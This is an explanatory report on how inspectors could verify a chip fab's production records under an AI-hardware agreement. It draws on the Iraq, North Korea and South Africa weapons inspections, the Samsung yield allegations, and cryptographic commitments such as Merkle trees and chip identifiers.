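Even a well-designed test can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose inspectors check 20 fabs for five years each, giving 100 annual declarations, and five of these omit 5% of output. If the inspectors use three independent sources, without the counters, and set a threshold that 5% of honest declarations would exceed, they should expect about four correct alarms and five false ones. If they add the counters as a fourth source and raise the threshold to three standard errors, they should still expect about four correct alarms, but only about a one in eight chance of any false alarm. An alarm should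 therefore start an investigation, and a finding of falsification should require more evidence.

1. Fix the thresholds beforehand. Before seeing the fab's figures, inspectors should write down which sources they will use, how large the errors are, which tests they will run and what would justify dropping a source. They should estimate the errors from products or years that nobody had a reason to falsify. If they discover a mistake in the plan later, they should report the results of both the original and the corrected test.

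2. Seek innocent explanations. The fab should explain the discrepancy in writing before it learns what the other sources show, so that it cannot adjust its explanation to fit them. Inspectors should also look for explanations themselves, because the fab's current staff may not know what happened five years earlier.

3. Test what each explanation predicts. The table shows how each would affect four measurements, compared with what the log implies.

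| Explanation | Lithography counters | Etching counters | Blank wafers used | Photoresist used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden wafers | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Reprinted patterns missing from the log | Higher | Same | Same | Higher |
| Extra runs of reused test wafers | Higher | Higher | Same | Higher |
| Wrong figure for photoresist per wafer | Same | Same | Same | Higher |
| Blank wafers broken in storage | Same | Same | Higher | Same |

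If blank-wafer use is 5% too high, reprinting cannot be the whole explanation. The fab could claim that breakage explains the rest, but it would need evidence of both reprinting and breakage. If the fab claims that the extra wafers were experimental, the inspector would have to find out what happened to them afterwards, because experimental wafers would produce the same pattern as hidden ones.

4. Report graded conclusions. A simple verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" would hide how strong the evidence was. Kennedy, who studies fraud in academic research at the University of Edinburgh, notes that investigations after the fact are often controversial because of the limits of such evidence. A government accused of breaking an arms agreement would dispute it even harder. The grades might look like this.

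| Grade | Evidence required | What inspectors would report |
|---|---|---|
| No discrepancy found | Combined gap below 1.64 standard errors, and sources that agree | The smallest gap they had a 90% chance of detecting |
| Unresolved | Gap above 1.64 standard errors, sources that disagree, or too few records | The range of possible output and the records that could narrow it |
| Probable falsification | Gap above three standard errors including shared errors, support from at least one outside source, and no innocent explanation that fits | The likely number of hidden wafers, with its uncertainty |
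| Established falsification | Direct evidence, such as the missing lots in an old backup, confirmed by another source | The altered records and, if known, who altered them |

With four independent sources, the first grade would mean that inspectors would probably have noticed 8,700 hidden wafers but could easily have missed 2,000.

With a shared error of 2%, the gap in the running example would be 2.1 standard errors and would be graded "unresolved". If the inspectors could count the test wafers well enough to reduce that error to 1%, the gap would rise to 3.1 standard errors and could support a finding of probable falsification. If they recovered the records of the 480 deleted lots from a backup, and the vendors' counter readings confirmed them, the size of the standard errors would hardly matter.

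## See how such checks fared in past inspections

Nobody seems to have published a case in which inspectors caught a fab falsifying its production log, though the chipmaker Samsung has faced allegations of false production figures. The best evidence of how such checks work against a government comes from weapons inspections in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. In Iraq and North Korea, inspectors were much better at showing that a declaration was wrong than at working out the true figure.

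### Iraq's growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to check the declarations and oversee the weapons' destruction. Iraq claimed that its biological programme had been a small research project with ten staff.

UNSCOM compared this claim with Iraq's purchases. The United Nations (1995) reported that an Iraqi state agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted at least 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Iraq called the quantity a one-off mistake.

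The details of the shipment made it hard to believe that the purchase was a mistake. Hospitals normally buy media in packages of a kilogram or less, because it spoils soon after opening, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had bought only a few types, which suited anthrax and botulinum but did not include the ones hospitals use most. The health ministry also kept making its usual small purchases. Only months after the agency bought 2¼ tonnes of two media, the ministry bought more of the same two by the kilogram.

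UNSCOM found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the war. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not sent the hospitals any replacements, although it still had plenty. At first Iraq produced documents showing deliveries to a ministry store and some regional health centres, but it later admitted it had "recreated" them. It had also falsified a certificate for an imported fermenter (a tank for growing bacteria). The certificate named a different site from the one where Iraq planned to install the fermenter.

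The purchases led inspectors to the weapons programme but did not reveal all of it. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that UNSCOM tried to draw up a balance of growth media and equipment in autumn 1994. The result strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that a supposed animal feed factory at Al Hakam had made biological weapons. Inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and confronted the government in February 1995.

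Until 1 July 1995, Iraq denied making biological agents. It then admitted making large quantities of two, but said it had never put them into weapons. On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad and received asylum in Jordan. Ten days later, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

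Inspectors also strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated the figures in its July draft to account for the missing growth media. UNSCOM had published the size of the shortfall three months earlier, so Iraq knew what total its new account had to reach. A fab that learned how many blank wafers its suppliers had recorded could likewise falsify its own records to match.

### Missiles, bombs and tail sections

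UNSCOM's account of imported missiles was much more precise because the country that sold them supplied the serial numbers of their engines and other parts. The table, based on the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), shows what Iraq said happened to the missiles.

| Use or disposal | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
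| War with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | Iraqi documents, some confirmed by independent sources |
| Tests and development, 1985–90 | 69 | Iraqi documents, some confirmed by independent sources |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all confirmed by independent sources |
| Destruction under UN supervision, 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Secret destruction by Iraq, 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and the remains of 83 engines |
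| Total | 819 | |

In November 1997, UNSCOM's members were satisfied that they could account for 817 of the 819.

In 1992 Iraq claimed to have secretly destroyed 89 missiles, but the United Nations reported three years later that the real number was 83. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide that it was making its own missile engines. A forger who records good wafers as scrap does much the same thing.

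UNSCOM's accounting of Iraq's chemical bombs depended on how many Iraq had used in the 1980s. In July 1998, an inspector found a document listing the bombs used, but Iraqi officials took it and refused to return it. It listed about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared using. If its figures were right, Iraq could have had about 6,000 more bombs left in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed.

Another problem was the R-400, a bomb that Iraq had filled with both chemical and biological agents. Iraq declared that it had made 1,550 and destroyed more than 1,000 itself, but about 500 were too badly damaged for inspectors to count. UNSCOM therefore asked what had happened to the parachute tail sections. Their number would show how many bombs Iraq could have made at most, but not what it had put in them. The supply of high-bandwidth memory similarly limits how many AI processors a company can assemble.

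Iraq supplied the information, but inspectors still had to check it on the ground. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program*, Iraq claimed to have destroyed more R-400 bombs than it admitted making.

Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that nobody needed to account for them because the agent would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells from an old storage site, and the mustard agent in them was still 94–97% pure after seven years.

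### What investigators found after 2003

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 with many of these questions still open. In the January 1999 report, UNSCOM argued that if Iraq could not settle the main ones, this "would point to more ominous explanations" for other gaps in its declarations. When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, started its own list of unresolved issues from the same report. The American and British governments cited some of the missing material as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons, and invaded in March 2003.

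The American-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) then searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its hidden stocks in the early 1990s. Over the following years, American troops did find several thousand chemical shells, rockets and bombs left over from before 1991. Iraq had tried to preserve some of its expertise and equipment. Several sources told the investigators that biological pesticide research at Al Hakam had been a cover for keeping the factory's capabilities.

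Iraq had already given a similar explanation for the missing weapons. UNSCOM (1998) quotes a November 1997 letter in which Iraq told the Security Council that the secret destruction was "carried out entirely unrecorded" because nobody had expected to have to prove it. Inspectors had good reason to doubt this, since Iraq had often claimed that documents did not exist and then produced them, but the weapons do seem to have gone.

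The 39 tonnes of growth media helped to show that Iraq once had a biological weapons programme, but not whether it still had any weapons. Comparing a fab's log with its suppliers' files has the same limitation. If a government secretly made 360,000 AI processors, the tool counters and invoices would be the same whether it kept the chips or destroyed them before inspectors arrived. Inspectors who find falsification should therefore estimate how many chips the fab made, and leave it to a separate investigation to find out how many still exist.

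### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, physical samples exposed a false declaration within months. According to IAEA (1993), a briefing to the Security Council by Hans Blix, then the agency's head, North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992. North Korea said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in 1990, and that it had done this only once at its new plant. The process, called reprocessing, dissolves used reactor fuel and leaves behind radioactive waste. Inspectors took samples of both the plutonium and the waste.

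The two should have matched. The mixture of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) in used fuel depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and it changes afterwards at a known rate. For example, about 5% of plutonium-241 turns into americium each year. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since indicates when someone separated the plutonium.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch meant that there had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

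Inspectors could not tell from samples how much plutonium was missing, because a drop of waste has the same mixture of isotopes whether it comes from a bottle or a large tank. Blix said the amount could be grams or kilograms. To narrow it down, inspectors would have had to find and measure the rest of the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram would leave about 200 cubic metres of waste.

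Satellite images revealed two likely waste sites. Inspectors had visited one of them, a building that appeared to have a single storey, but earlier images showed another storey below ground. At the other site, images showed workers covering the ground with earth, and new landscaping had hidden the road. In February 1993, the agency asked for access to both sites and for the historical operating records. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

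North Korea did not hand over operating records until May 2008, when it gave American officials about 18,000 pages, dating back to 1986, on the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The officials reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper, although North Korea denied having a uranium enrichment programme. North Korea never agreed on terms for the sampling that could have tested the records, and it expelled the inspectors in April 2009.

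No public study seems to have established whether the records were accurate. North Korea had known since 1992 which parts of its story the samples contradicted, so it had 16 years to write one that fit them. North Korea would have found it much harder to tailor the records if inspectors had copied them in 1992, before discussing their laboratory results.

### South Africa's uranium

The IAEA's work in South Africa is the closest of these cases to auditing an old production log. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 and gave the agency a list of its nuclear material. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The highly enriched uranium for the bombs came from a pilot plant at Valindaba, which had closed in 1990. Inspectors therefore had to work out its past production from the daily operating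 records.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in the bombs. An enrichment plant divides it into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less, so the quantities should balance:

Uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste + losses

The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. South Africa then gave the inspectors more records and access to former staff. In 1993 the inspectors concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the declaration. They also found no sign that the list of material was incomplete, though this did not prove it was complete.

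Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the waste. If a plant has 300 tonnes of waste uranium and the estimate of its uranium-235 content is off by 0.02 percentage points, the balance will be off by 60 kilograms. That is about enough for one of South Africa's bombs, which each contained roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An operator who recorded the waste carelessly in 1980 could have caused such an error without intending to hide anything.

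South Africa's declaration was easier to verify than most fabs' would be, because its government had given up the bombs and wanted other countries to believe it. The government had ordered many documents about the weapons destroyed, but it kept the plant's operating records and let inspectors go wherever they asked. The case shows that old production records can support an honest declaration, but it is much weaker evidence that they would expose a dishonest one, since nobody is known to have altered these records.

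### Nuclear archaeology

In a field called nuclear archaeology, researchers have developed ways to check such records against the physical remains of production. Most work on reactors has used permanent parts, such as the graphite blocks in some reactors. The graphite contains traces of other elements, and the neutrons that make plutonium in the fuel also change the isotopes in those traces. A laboratory can measure this change to estimate how many neutrons passed through the graphite, and from that how much plutonium the reactor made in its lifetime. The change accumulates with use, like the count on a chipmaking tool, and nobody can reset it without replacing the graphite.

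Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, studied whether reprocessing waste could provide similar information. Their method starts with a range of possible reactors and fuel histories, predicts the isotopes each would leave, and works out which histories best fit a sample. They tested it on 600 simulated samples from three kinds of reactor, including one modelled on the North Korean reactor that produced the disputed plutonium. The method identified the wrong kind of reactor for one sample and could not decide between two kinds for another.

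A second test used simulated waste from two batches of fuel mixed together, as might happen in a storage tank. The method generally estimated well how much energy each batch had produced and how long ago it had left the reactor, although real tanks may contain waste from many more batches. Jung and colleagues had no measurements from real waste, and their simulated samples came from the same simplified models that the method used to interpret them, so the tests could not reveal errors in those models.

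Physical traces are useful because rewriting a document does not change them, but inspectors usually need documents to interpret them. Graphite can show a reactor's total production without showing how much occurred in a particular year, and a waste sample can show the fuel's history without showing how much fuel there was. Records can supply those details, and inspectors can use the traces to check whether the records are plausible.

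A fab has few parts like the graphite in a reactor, because technicians clean or replace most of the surfaces that wear out. The chips themselves are more promising, because many contain a permanent code with the lot number, the wafer number and the chip's position on the wafer, which engineers use to trace faults. If an inspector read the code on a working AI processor and its lot was missing from the production log, that would be strong evidence that someone had deleted the lot. In the running example, a single chip from any of the 480 deleted lots would be enough. Like the North Korean samples, though, the chip would not show how much had been hidden in total, and a careful government would keep all the secret chips away from places inspectors could visit.

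### The allegations at Samsung

The best-known allegation of false production figures at an advanced chipmaker concerns Samsung's yields. In February 2022, the South Korean outlet Infostock Daily reported that Samsung was investigating whether executives had falsified yields for its 5- and 4-nanometre processes. The investigators also wanted to know where the money for improving yields had gone, according to SamMobile's *Fraud at Samsung's chip division under investigation after huge order loss* (2022). SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues* describes later reports that the chipmaking division had lied about yields to customers and Samsung's chairman.

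The suspicion seems to have come from comparing deliveries with orders. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* repeats an unnamed Samsung official's statement that the company had struggled to deliver enough chips to meet orders, which raised doubts about the reported yields. Other reports put the yield of a 4-nanometre phone processor that Samsung made for Qualcomm at 35%. If Samsung had planned for 70%, each wafer would have produced half as many working chips as expected, and Qualcomm would have noticed the shortage without seeing Samsung's records.

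Much less is known for certain. Samsung said that such reviews were routine and gave no details. Android Police's *Samsung admits to shareholders what the world already knew* reports that the head of the chip division acknowledged yield problems at a shareholder meeting in March 2022. The Elec reports that on a call with analysts the next month, Samsung denied that it still had a yield problem but admitted delays in increasing 4-nanometre production. These admissions show that production had been difficult, but they don't show that anyone had lied about it. Samsung does not appear to have published the results of the review.

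Even if the allegations are true, the case is only a partial guide to catching a government that hides chips. The Samsung executives allegedly overstated their yield, which would leave customers short of chips. A government hiding AI processors would understate the yield, so ordinary customers would receive all the chips they had been told to expect and have no reason to complain.

### What exposed each problem

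| Case | Records | Physical samples | Foreign suppliers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, biological weapons | Imports far exceeded hospital use | Little role in the first discovery | Helped inspectors check purchases | A general's departure led to fuller admissions |
| Iraq, missiles | Accounted for most of the missiles | Engine remains confirmed destruction | Serial numbers made the count possible | Iraqi admissions helped correct earlier figures |
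| North Korea | Unavailable until 2008 | Exposed the false declaration | No known role | No known role |
| South Africa | Supported the declaration | Helped check the uranium stock | No important role | Former staff helped explain the records |
| Samsung, allegations only | Deliveries reportedly fell short of orders | No known role | No known role | An unnamed official described the doubts |

Insiders had the largest effect in Iraq. In June 1995, UNSCOM reported that it had done most of what the Security Council required on missiles and chemical weapons. After Hussein Kamel left Iraq in August, inspectors obtained a large cache of documents that contradicted this assessment. Iraq had said it made the nerve agent VX only in a laboratory, in 1987 and 1988. The documents showed that the work had run from 1985 to 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale. They also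 showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for the chemical weapons programme. UNSCOM later acknowledged that it had reached many of its earlier conclusions by accepting Iraq's declarations at face value.

None of these cases shows that inspectors could reliably find a 5% error in a large factory's output. Iraq's imports of growth media were nearly 200 times its hospitals' annual use, so a rough comparison was enough to make inspectors suspicious. In North Korea, the uncertainty ranged from grams to kilograms. Only the missile count, with two missing out of 819, or about 0.2%, came close to the precision a fab inspector would need. Inspectors could be that precise because they were counting individual missiles with serial numbers from a foreign supplier, rather than estimating production from a quantity of material.

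Wafers are also separate objects, and their makers often engrave an identity code on each blank before shipping it. If a foreign supplier still had the codes for all 310,000 blanks it sold to the fab in a year, inspectors could compare them with the codes in the production log and the test wafer records. The codes of the 12,000 hidden wafers would be missing from both. The fab could still claim that those wafers had broken in storage, but it would have to explain the loss of 12,000 particular wafers, delivered on known dates in known boxes.

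## Fix today's records so that later changes show

Iraq and North Korea had years to rewrite their records before inspectors could study them. A fab can make such rewriting detectable in the records it makes from now on by publishing a commitment, a short code computed from a set of records. If anyone changes one of the records, the set no longer matches the code. Outsiders who saved the code can use it years later to check the records the fab hands over.

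### Four records and one changed wafer count

A commitment starts with hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one, called the root. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only the root remains.

The table shows a tree for four lots. The fab publishes the root, and a forger later changes the count for lot 3 from 25 wafers to 20. The hashes are invented and far too short for real use. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

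| Data | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, 25 wafers | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| Lot 2, 24 wafers | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| Lot 3, 25 wafers, changed to 20 | e552 | 41bd |
| Lot 4, 23 wafers | 08d6 | 08d6 |
| Lots 1 and 2 | b2e9 | b2e9 |
| Lots 3 and 4 | 7a30 | f914 |
| Root | 5cc8 | d063 |

To keep the original root, the forger would need a false record for lot 3 that also gives e552. Finding one would take about 65,000 attempts with a four-character hash, but about 10<sup>77</sup> with SHA-256.

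The fab can also reveal one record without the others. To prove that lot 3 was in the set, the fab hands over the lot 3 record, the hash of lot 4 and the combined hash of lots 1 and 2. The inspector computes the root from these and compares it with the published one. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a year's production log with 20 million entries needs about 25 hashes.

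The inspector now has the hash of lot 4 and could try every plausible wafer count until one matched. To prevent this, the fab adds a long secret random number to each record before hashing it. It has to keep these numbers, because nobody can check the records without them.

The fab could still change a record, compute a new root and claim it was the old one. A trusted timestamp prevents this. An outside service adds the date and time to the root and digitally signs the result, and the signature stops matching if anyone alters the date.

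### From laboratory notebooks to public logs

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted a digital equivalent of a scientist's notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add an entry later. In their system, a time-stamping service receives only a document's hash, so it never sees the contents. Because the service might still agree to sign a false date, they offered two solutions.

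The first method links the timestamps. Each timestamp includes details of the one before, so a false one would have to fit into a chain that other customers already hold. The second uses the document's hash to choose witnesses at random from a large group. If half the group would lie and the system requires 80 witnesses, a forger would need about 10<sup>24</sup> attempts to find a document whose witnesses were all dishonest.

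Haber and Stornetta also pointed out that a company could stamp all its documents routinely, before anyone knew which would be incriminating. It could put the hashes of a day's documents in a list and stamp only the list. The list would also show if a document later disappeared. This suits a fab because a wafer count may become inconvenient only years later, when governments start negotiating.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, added Merkle trees so one root could cover documents from many users. They suggested printing the root in a newspaper, because libraries keep copies. They also corrected the method for renewing a timestamp when its hash function is becoming unsafe. The owner has to stamp the document and the old certificate together with a newer function before anyone breaks the old function.

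The largest system of this kind protects websites. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real site. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 fake certificates, some of which helped intercept traffic from Iran. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, Google responded by launching the first public certificate log in 2013, and Chrome and Apple began requiring logging for new certificates in 2018. The logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates.

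The operators of these logs can prove that entries have only been added. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a "consistency proof", a short list of hashes showing that a later version of a log contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged. For a log of 20 million records, the proof contains at most 26 hashes. In 2017 the logs helped show that WoSign, a Chinese certificate company, had backdated certificates, much as a forger might change the completion date of a production lot.

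A log's operator can still show different versions to different people. Izenpe, a Spanish operator, did this by accident in 2016 after using its signing key for testing, and was removed from the system. A fab could do it deliberately, giving one root to foreign inspectors and another to its own government, unless everyone could see the same published root.

Certificate logs also have an incentive for completeness that a fab's register would lack, because browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without proof of logging. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the logging into the certificate itself. A declared data centre could likewise refuse unregistered chips, but a secret one would have no reason to.

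### A proposal for TSMC

Naci Cankaya has proposed that TSMC use a Merkle tree to protect its record of the chips it has made. TSMC would add the identifiers of each new batch to the tree and publish only the new root, without having to reveal the identifiers or the size of the batch. Inspectors with clearance could see them later if necessary.

The identifier, usually called an electronic chip ID (ECID), is a permanent code that typically gives a chip's lot, wafer and position on the wafer. The test equipment writes it into the chip during the wafer test by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. IEEE-USA InSight put the price of a reader at less than $250 when the industry adopted a standard for these identifiers in 2013.

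Some chips also let software read the identifier. NVIDIA's *System ECID Information* explains how to do this on its processors for cars whose system settings allow it. The software returns a hashed version, so an inspector could not read the lot number from it. The register would have to contain the same hash, or NVIDIA would have to help match the hash to the register's entry.

People disagree about how easily a forger could change an identifier. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) calls this kind of identification "susceptible to tampering". Cankaya argues that an attacker could damage an identifier by blowing more fuses, but could choose a new one freely only by opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam. Doing that to 360,000 chips seems impractical. Damaging all the identifiers would be easier, but thousands of unreadable identifiers would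 prompt an inspector to ask why.

Several of the proposal's claims about TSMC are assumptions. Cankaya writes in the title, and once in the text, that TSMC "most definitely" has the record, but elsewhere that TSMC "in all likelihood" has both the record and identifiers on all its chips. He infers this from the standard and from TSMC's need to trace faults, without citing a TSMC document. In 2013 the chair of the group that wrote the standard predicted that most digital chips would have these identifiers five years after the standard gained a foothold. Cankaya is probably right that TSMC can identify its AI chips, but that doesn't show that every die has an entry in the record or how long TSMC keeps the entries.

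If TSMC keeps these records for only five years, it may start deleting those of the first H100 processors in 2027. A root published now would reveal only later changes to the old records. If someone altered a 2023 entry last year, the tree would contain the altered version.

The register would be more useful if it included test results. If a forger records good dies as faulty, their identifiers stay in the register, so an inspector who finds one of these dies in a working processor would not notice a missing entry. If the register also listed the die as faulty, the inspector could see that the record contradicts the working processor.

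### Testing the register with chips in use

Inspectors can test a register by reading identifiers from chips in data centres and asking the fab to prove that each one is in the tree. If a share p of the chips available for sampling is missing from the register, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 5% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>) of including at least one missing chip. The same chance requires a sample of 299 if 1% are missing, and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are. These numbers hardly depend on how many chips exist, so inspectors could test a register of seven million chips in a few days.

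The calculation fails if inspectors cannot sample the unregistered chips. Suppose the fab in the running example makes only AI processors, with 30 good dies per wafer. It has 7.2 million registered chips and 360,000 unregistered ones. If the government keeps all the unregistered chips at a military site, inspectors will find none of them, however many samples they take elsewhere. If a tenth of them end up in ordinary data centres, they make up about 0.5% of the chips there, and inspectors need about 600 samples.

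Inspectors should therefore also look for chips where hidden ones are most likely to appear, such as in smugglers' shipments, second-hand markets and repair shops. Cankaya mentions an American case from December 2025, in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA processors to China. A chip missing from the register could have an innocent explanation, such as a misread code or an engineering sample that the fab never registered, so inspectors should reread the code and ask the fab about the chip. They also need to know who made the chip, because one from SMIC would not be in TSMC's register.

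The register can also show which chips are unaccounted for. If it lists 7.2 million chips and a census finds 6.9 million, inspectors can identify the other 300,000. To find out who last had them, they would need a record of each sale. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) proposes a shared ledger in which manufacturers register a hash of each chip's identifier and companies record every transfer.

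### False entries, missing lots and deleted files

If someone enters 20 wafers instead of 25 before the fab computes the root, the commitment preserves the false number. If the fab leaves out the 480 secret lots from the start, the root will still match the incomplete log. Cankaya considers a false original record a somewhat contrived threat, because it would require making secret chips before governments really wanted them and pressuring TSMC without anyone noticing. That view is reasonable for TSMC's past production, but much less so for a state-controlled fab after an agreement begins.

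A commitment can make an omission riskier, though it cannot prove that the fab left nothing out. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a Merkle tree for a possible declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. The design divides the map into 151,200 points and gives each one an entry in the tree, which contains either a site's details or a statement that there is no site. If the United States suspected a location, North Korea would have to reveal the entry for it. A fab could similarly commit to an entry for every possible lot number. An inspector who found a chip from an undeclared lot would then have the fab's own earlier statement that the lot did not exist.

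More frequent commitments leave less time to falsify records. If the fab publishes a root once a year, a forger has up to a year to decide which lots to hide. If it publishes one every hour, each root covers about 2,300 new entries. A forger who decides to hide a lot six weeks after it started then has to explain about 500 steps already in the tree, and could falsely record the lot as scrapped but could no longer erase it.

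Tool vendors, wafer suppliers and packaging plants should also commit to their own records. Each could publish a root on the same day, before anyone compares their figures. Iraq was able to adjust its account of growth media because it knew the size of the shortfall, but a fab that saw only its suppliers' hashes would not know what total to match. If a government later made the suppliers change their figures, the change would be detectable.

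A root cannot restore deleted data, so the fab should be required to keep the records and their random numbers for at least as long as the chips might work. Ten years would be a cautious minimum for AI processors. The production log takes up only about 20 gigabytes a year, and an encrypted copy stored abroad, with the key split among several countries, would protect it from deletion.

Spot checks are the best way to catch false first entries, because even secret wafers have to pass through the fab's tools. With 40 secret lots a month and a three-month cycle, about 120 of the 2,520 lots in the fab at any time would be secret. If inspectors arrived without warning and chose 62 carriers at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one secret lot. They would have to choose from the carriers on the factory floor, because the secret lots would not be on the fab's list. A machine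 could then count the wafers in each chosen carrier and read their codes, and the inspectors could compare the results with the latest committed entries.

### Checking records without exposing trade secrets

A fab has good reasons to keep its log from inspectors, because the log would show how many chips each customer ordered, how many worked and how the fab made them. The neutral verification bodies that Ilhan and colleagues propose could check the log without passing on its contents. One possible arrangement for a production log has four steps.

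1. The fab and its suppliers publish their roots.

2. The neutral body chooses records at random. It must do this after publication, so that the fab cannot prepare only those records.

3. The fab opens the chosen records on a computer in a sealed room on its own site. The body's staff check them against the roots and compare them with the suppliers' records.

4. The body reports any discrepancies and the agreed totals, and leaves the records behind.

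Nuclear inspectors have used a physical version of the same idea. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the objects that carried warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the objects' design (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors in a fab could similarly count wafers without seeing the patterns on them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce how much even the neutral body sees. Such a proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A fab could use one to prove that the wafer counts in its committed records add up to 240,000, without showing any lot. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system of this kind. Each warhead has a "passport" of linked commitments, and every update comes with a proof that the change obeyed the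 treaty. To avoid relying on one country's standards, the system combines American and Russian hash functions so that the result stays secure if either one does. An agreement with China could include a Chinese function in the same way.

The proof is reliable only if the records behind it are. Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia keep accurate warhead inventories because mistakes could lead to lost or stolen weapons, and because a fake second database would be risky to maintain. A fab also needs an accurate MES to move its wafers, but it could filter out the secret lots before computing the root. The neutral body would therefore have to check the software that builds the tree, preferably by comparing the records it includes with messages taken directly from the tools.

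Ilhan and colleagues also recommend stricter checks for chips where an attack would do the most damage. If a fab followed this advice by committing only the production records of its AI processors, a forger could avoid the checks by labelling AI processors as phone chips. Commitments take little effort, so the fab should make them for every lot and focus only the more laborious checks, such as reading wafer codes, on AI processors. It should still run those checks on some randomly chosen phone chip lots.

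### What fabs have adopted so far

No fab appears to have published a commitment to its production log or chip identifiers, and there is no sign that TSMC has adopted Cankaya's proposal. The warhead system is still a prototype, which its developers showed to the US State Department in 2023.

The chip industry has discussed similar ideas. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a talk in which an AMD speaker said that every major step from making the wafer to distributing the chip should leave a secure record that nobody can change. The speaker was describing a goal rather than a system already in use.

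PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes NVIDIA software that estimates where chips already in data centres are, based on how long their messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers. Operators choose whether to install it, so someone running a secret data centre can leave it out.
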